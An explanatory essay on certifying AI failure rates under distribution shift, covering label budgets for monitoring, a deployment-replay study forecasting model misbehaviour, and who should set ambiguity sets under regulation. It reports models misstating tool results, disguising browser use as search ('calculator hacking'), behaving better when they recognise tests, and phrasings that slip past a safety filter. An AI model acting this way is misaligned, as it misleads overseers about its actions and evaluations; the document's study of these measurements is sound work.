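Some distances, such as maximum mean discrepancy, are easier to estimate. Maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over a large family of smooth functions. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) notes that it is less affected by high dimensions. But it limits a system's risk directly only if the loss is smooth in the same sense. The filter's loss jumps at 2.326, so with the usual smooth families a small discrepancy doesn't directly limit its failure rate.

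Even the arithmetic can be a problem. In Guo's portfolio experiment, only about two-thirds of the distance calculations reached the required numerical accuracy.

### Labels, and how many it takes

Step 3 needs people or some other reliable judge to label outcomes, but it doesn't need a distance. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labels it takes to certify one of their gates. Suppose the gate must have an error rate of at most 10% among the answers it lets through, and its true error rate is 5%. The owner needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of certifying it with 95% confidence. If the owner wants separate certificates for 50 groups, each group needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407, because it takes far more evidence to tell 9% from 10% than 5% from 10%.

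A gate with too little evidence has to refuse more often. When Priye and colleagues certified a language model's choice of software tools, the gate let through every call at a target of 70% correct, but only 17% of calls at a target of 90%.

Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect and available immediately, but monitoring them can't detect a conditional shift that leaves their distribution unchanged, because any statistic computed from them keeps the same distribution too. A monitor that uses only scores would therefore miss the new phrasing that gets past the filter. One that uses the full text might detect the phrasing, but labels would still be needed to show that it causes failures.

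Detecting conditional shift from labels is slow. Priye and colleagues simulated it by turning some confident correct answers into errors. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, so it needed strong evidence at each one to avoid false alarms. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of shifts with a severity of 2.5%. The shift was artificial, and other monitors may do better, but labelling 5% of 2,000 requests gives any monitor only 100 labels, and a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the error rate adds only two or three errors among them.

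The filter's new phrasing raises its failure rate from 1% to 2.3%. In a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the owner needs about 600 labelled requests for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the owner labels 5% of requests, the filter will have handled 12,000 requests by then, and the phrasing will have caused about 150 extra failures. An owner can shorten the delay by labelling more traffic in the first days after launch or by releasing the system to a few users first.

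### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can test a new model on their conversations without choosing a distance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

1. They drew a random sample of user messages from an earlier model's traffic, along with the conversation up to that point, after software had removed identifying information.
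2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and a separate audit searched for new kinds.
4. The rates became forecasts for the new model. After release, the same graders measured the rates in real traffic.

The forecast assumes that the new model's users will behave like the old model's users. In effect, the ambiguity set contains only its centre, the distribution of old traffic. But this centre is much closer to real use than a collection of test prompts would be, and the last step shows how wrong the assumption was.

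The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

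| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

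Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods, including OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test in seven. The simulation's estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were also better for six of nine kinds of content. The team does not treat that result as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

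The other method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The team predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall, but it was not. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer can use the simulation to identify which behaviours are about to change, but for stable behaviours the previous model's rate is often the better forecast.

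### Where the errors came from

A replay can be inaccurate because the users change or because the simulation differs from the real system, for example in how its tools respond. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. The users are then the same, so any difference from the real rates comes from the simulation. Comparing that replay with the one on GPT-5.2's traffic shows the effect of the change in conversations.

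Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the live system's, a mismatch it has since fixed. Rates varied a lot from week to week under a single model, which suggests that developers should replay their most recent traffic.

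That factor of 2.5 measures the effect of a change in traffic on the failure rate, which is what an ambiguity set is supposed to limit. A density-ratio cap of 3 would have allowed for it in all 20 categories. Some kinds of request may still have become more than three times as common, since growth in one kind can offset a decline in another. The study also forecast only three releases, too few for a firm guarantee. Even if the next release is exchangeable with those three, the conformal rule gives only 75% confidence that its error for a given behaviour will be no larger than the largest so far.

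Sessions in which agents use many tools are harder to replay, because a new model can't safely repeat its predecessor's actions on live systems. The team instead used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model had to pick the real continuation of each session over a simulated one. It chose wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator had the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

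Replays are also harder to recognize as tests than traditional evaluations, in which a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of traditional evaluations.

### A version with public data

The team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Comparisons of two models based on WildChat correctly identified which would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. When the graders didn't have this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.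 Old public conversations can therefore give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common. They are less useful for agents, since WildChat contains only chats.

### What a replay cannot contain

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Old traffic also lacks the requests that people will write only because the new model exists, such as attacks designed for it or tasks that its predecessor couldn't do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

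An owner can allow for new requests by putting a contamination set around the replayed traffic. Suppose a replay forecasts 35 failures per 100,000 replies, and the owner assumes that at most 0.1% of deployment traffic will be of a wholly new kind. If every new request causes a failure, the upper limit is 135 failures per 100,000, and 100 of those come from the assumed 0.1%. Replaying more old conversations would make the forecast of 35 more precise but would not test the 0.1% assumption. The owner can check that only by sampling and labelling traffic after launch.

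## Who should choose the set

The assumption that at most 0.1% of traffic will be new is a judgement, and so is every other setting of an ambiguity set. By default, the person who builds the model makes these judgements. Namkoong describes the usual choice of set as arbitrary and driven mainly by mathematical convenience, with the details "left to the modeler". The choice matters because two reasonable sets can lead to opposite decisions.

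### One service, two rankings

Suppose a Finnish emergency service is choosing between two systems that sort incoming calls. A system fails when it marks an urgent call as routine. Of the urgent calls, 95% are in Finnish and 5% in Swedish. System A misses 0.8% of the Finnish calls and 4.8% of the Swedish ones. System B misses 1.5% of the calls in each language.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
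| Urgent calls missed at the current mix | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Limit over a KL ball of radius 0.02 | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| Limit over every mix of the two languages | 4.8% | 1.5% |

One analyst expects any change to be small and prefers the KL ball because nobody knows what will change. Another prefers the set of language mixes because the service may expand to the coast, where many people speak Swedish. The first analyst would buy A and the second would buy B.

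Part of their disagreement is about facts. A misses fewer urgent calls than B as long as less than 17.5% of urgent calls are in Swedish, and the KL ball includes shares only up to about 10%. Census figures and the service's own plans can show whether the share is likely to reach 17.5%.

But the analysts could agree that the share will stay at 5% and still disagree about the systems. Out of 100,000 urgent calls, A misses 1,000, including 240 in Swedish, and B misses 1,500, including 75 in Swedish. B catches 165 more Swedish calls than A but misses 665 more Finnish ones. We can't tell from data on callers' languages whether that trade is fair. Someone who thinks Swedish speakers are entitled to equal service may choose the second set without expecting the mix to change.

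### What evidence can settle

Choosing the set is partly a factual question about which shifts are likely, how large they will be and what they will do to the system. It also requires value judgments about whose failures count, how much worse one failure is than another, and how much caution to require. Caution usually has a drawback, such as the extra ordinary errors in Hu and colleagues' census model. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what an error does and to whom.

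The choice of confidence level is also partly a value judgement, but it affects how much data is needed. The conformal rule needs 19 past shifts for 95% confidence and 99 for 99% confidence. A regulator who insists on 99% may therefore be asking for more recorded shifts than any company has.

A single radius combines the shift the owner expects with the margin the owner wants. A radius of 0.05 could mean that the owner expects a shift of 0.05, or expects 0.01 and wants a wide margin. Critics can't dispute the expected shift or the margin unless the owner reports them separately.

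### Knowledge and stakes

The developer is best placed to do the technical work. It knows how the system was trained, holds the test data and the live traffic, and can recalculate a limit within hours if users find a new phrasing. It also knows the drawbacks of a larger set, such as the ordinary requests that the system would have to refuse.

People who work where the system will be used are better placed to name what will change. Felekis and colleagues give the example of a respiratory therapy moving from a city to a rural region. A local doctor could point out that ages and air quality differ but that patients recover by the same process. In Felekis and colleagues' tests, certificates that used a declared direction of change were several times tighter than general ones wherever both were informative. Few doctors could choose a KL radius, so an analyst should ask them for mechanisms, directions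 and plausible ranges, and then translate the answers into a set. People with local knowledge can also be wrong about the mechanism, as the retailer's promotion showed.

The people exposed to failure have the best claim to decide the value part, because they bear the losses. They may also know about failures missing from the data. Namkoong describes work with Tatsunori Hashimoto and others on an autocomplete service, where robust training counteracted a tendency for disparities between groups to grow. If a service works badly for a minority, its members may leave, so the next round of data contains fewer of them. Similarly, Swedish speakers who have had trouble with the emergency service might start calling in Finnish, so its records would understate the demand for Swedish. But exposed people are hard to assemble and often disagree. Some never use the system, such as a pedestrian whom a driverless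 car might hit.

An outside evaluator or regulator can be independent and can make certificates comparable by requiring a common set. A buyer can't directly compare certificates from two developers who each pick their own divergence. However, developers would train for the common set and might neglect shifts outside it. A regulator can reduce this problem by prescribing a minimum set and requiring applicants to enlarge it for shifts specific to their deployment.

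An algorithm can learn the set from more evidence than any committee could read, as with the learned ground costs described earlier. Someone still has to choose the algorithm's objective, and that person remains responsible for the set. Wu and colleagues chose the controller's running cost, but an algorithm trained to match past shifts could learn a different distance from the same data.

These claims concern different parts of the choice, so several parties can share it. A public authority could consult the people exposed to the risk, then define failure, name the groups that need separate limits, and set the confidence level and the margin. Field experts could list the mechanisms likely to change. The developer would supply its records of past shifts, and an outside assessor would check them and calculate the radius.

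### When the applicant draws the boundary

Suppose a regulator approves only filters with a certified failure rate below 5% and lets each applicant choose the ambiguity set. The filter's limit over an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.02 is 5.5%, so it fails. The applicant can get it approved without improving it:

- A radius of 0.016 instead of 0.02 lowers the limit to 4.9%.
- Order 2 instead of order 1 lowers it to 2.1%.
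- A ground cost that makes each change in difficulty ten times as expensive lowers it to 2.2%.

An applicant could offer a respectable argument for any of these. For example, it could defend the smaller radius by showing that no recent quarter moved by more than 0.015. The conflict of interest can affect even an honest applicant, because one who calculates the limit for dozens of sets will naturally look harder for faults in the sets on which the filter fails.

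Declaring the set before any deployment data arrive, as in the checking procedure described earlier, does not solve this problem, because the applicant can already see from the test data which sets favour the filter. To prevent selection, the set must be fixed before the applicant sees the test results or chosen by someone who has not seen them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) raise a similar concern about providers selecting favourable metrics in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

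Tuning the distance to the system's own performance makes the conflict worse. In Wu and colleagues' formulation, the safety constraint and the running cost take their worst cases over the same ambiguity set. An unrestricted search for a controller with a lower running cost could weaken the constraint by raising the cost that the distance assigns to dangerous disturbances. Their rule for adjusting the radius prevents this. For the filter, the rule would multiply the radius by ten when the cost of changing difficulty is multiplied by ten, so scores could move as far as before and the limit would return to 5.5%.

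A regulator could apply the same principle to any tuned distance by requiring the new set to contain the old one. But the rule preserves whatever radius the applicant started with, so the regulator would also have to control that radius.

Developers can reply that only they have the data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations, because they are private and laboratories usually can't share them. Public collections of chats are only a rough substitute.

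The developer's access to traffic data is a good reason for it to supply the evidence, but a weak one for letting it choose the radius. A regulator can write the rule for setting the radius in advance, such as the largest of the last 19 quarterly shifts plus a fixed margin. An assessor can apply that rule on the developer's own computers without taking any conversations away. The assessor still needs freedom to choose what to examine and to publish an unfavourable result. Before a launch in a new country, the developer has no traffic from that country, and local experts may know more than it does. The value judgements in the choice do not depend on traffic data.

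### Operating domains for driverless vehicles

Vehicle makers already declare the conditions in which their automated systems should work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines this domain as the operating conditions a maker specifically designs a system for, including restrictions on weather, place, time of day and type of road. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes an international standard for specifying such a domain, with a hierarchy of conditions and a common format.

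A domain lists which conditions may occur but not how often. Suppose a car has one serious failure per million kilometres in dry weather and 100 per million in rain, and its domain includes both. It would have about 6 failures per million kilometres in a city where 5% of the driving is in rain, and about 31 in a city where 30% is. Both cities are within the domain, but a failure rate measured in the first does not apply to the second. If the rate for each kind of weather stays the same, the domain alone guarantees only that the overall rate is at most 100 per million, the rate in rain.

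A domain has a practical advantage over a ball of distributions because a car can enforce its domain. If the domain excludes snow, the car can stop or hand control to a driver when it detects snow. A filter can't detect from a single request that the mix of requests has left a KL ball.

The regulator and the maker sometimes share the choice. The French transport directorate (DGITM, 2022) quotes a rule for automated lane-keeping systems that defines the domain by the conditions for which the system is designed "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". The regulator sets the outer boundary, and the maker may choose a narrower domain inside it.

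On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Makers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under the draft rules, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the maker describes the domain and presents a safety case, an organized argument that it has found the hazards, reduced them and tested the system enough for its intended scope. After launch, the maker monitors the vehicles, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authorities. Independent auditors must also examine the maker's safety management system (Alvarez, *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

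Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that the safety case cover dependencies between the values of conditions as well as between the conditions themselves. For example, a car might be safe at 100 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only at 60 in rain. Under a July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026), countries may decline to apply the adopted regulation.

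According to these accounts, the rules require a description of the conditions, an argument and monitoring. They don't mention a distance between distributions or a radius.

### What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets robustness duties for high-risk systems, including those that classify emergency calls, but these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved their starting dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as classifying emergency calls, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws regulate.

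The provider, usually the developer, sets the first boundary. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. The AI Act extends this boundary to reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable human behaviour outside the intended purpose, so a provider can't avoid responsibility for an obvious misuse by leaving it out of the instructions.

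The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers to evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A worst-case failure rate over a declared ambiguity set could serve as such a threshold, but the wording also appears to allow a failure rate on one fixed test set. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. Providers must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but the article gives those groups no part in the decision.

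The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear what level this means in practice, and note that the Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. That work could produce a standard distance, though the article doesn't mention one.

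Outside checks are also limited. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, before the Digital Omnibus amended it, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. Only biometric systems may need a check by a notified body, an independent organization that assesses compliance. Even then, providers can choose self-assessment if they fully apply the official standards.

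None of these articles requires a distance or a radius, so a provider could comply with all of them without stating how far deployment may shift before its test results stop being informative.

### What an outsider would need to see

Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to give its tested levels of accuracy and robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the test data and the system's performance for particular groups. The emergency service could learn from them that System A does worse in Swedish, but not whether a stated failure rate would still hold after a 0.02 shift in difficulty.

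To judge that, an outsider needs the set and an account of how it was chosen. A disclosure for the filter might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a case and a failure | One request; the filter wrongly lets it through |
| Nominal distribution | A smooth curve fitted to a million scores from last quarter, without business accounts |
| Distance and ground cost | Order-1 Wasserstein on the difficulty score; outcomes can't change at a fixed score |
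| Radius and its parts | 0.02: past shifts 0.015, sampling error 0.002, margin 0.003 |
| Who chose, and when | Regulator set the rule before testing; developer supplied 19 past quarterly shifts |
| Limit and method | 5.5%, from an exact calculation |
| Limit at other radii | 2.2% at 0.002; 21% at 0.2 |
| Shifts inside the set | Every request becomes 0.015 points harder |
| Shifts outside the set | A phrasing that lowers the weak spot to 2; a new attack that scores 10 and makes up 0.5% of traffic |
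| Groups and severity | Separate limits for each language and each level of harm |
| Checks after launch | Labels for a random 5% of requests; certificate withdrawn if the failure rate exceeds the limit |
| Track record | How often past deployments stayed inside the declared set and within the limit |

Reporting the limits at other radii reduces the developer's power over the result, because readers can apply their own radius. A regulator who requires a failure rate below 5% can see that the filter qualifies only up to a radius of about 0.0165. Namkoong similarly recommends using distributional robustness as a diagnostic. In one example, a research finding stops holding in some subpopulation that makes up 80% of the people studied, which alerts readers that a modest change in the population could overturn it.

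Developers may object that publishing a list of shifts outside the set would help attackers choose targets. That is a fair reason to give the details of a working attack only to the regulator and the assessor. The developer can still publish the guarantee's general condition, which is that outcomes at a given score must not change. Readers can work out from that condition alone that the guarantee doesn't cover new phrasings that get familiar requests past the filter.
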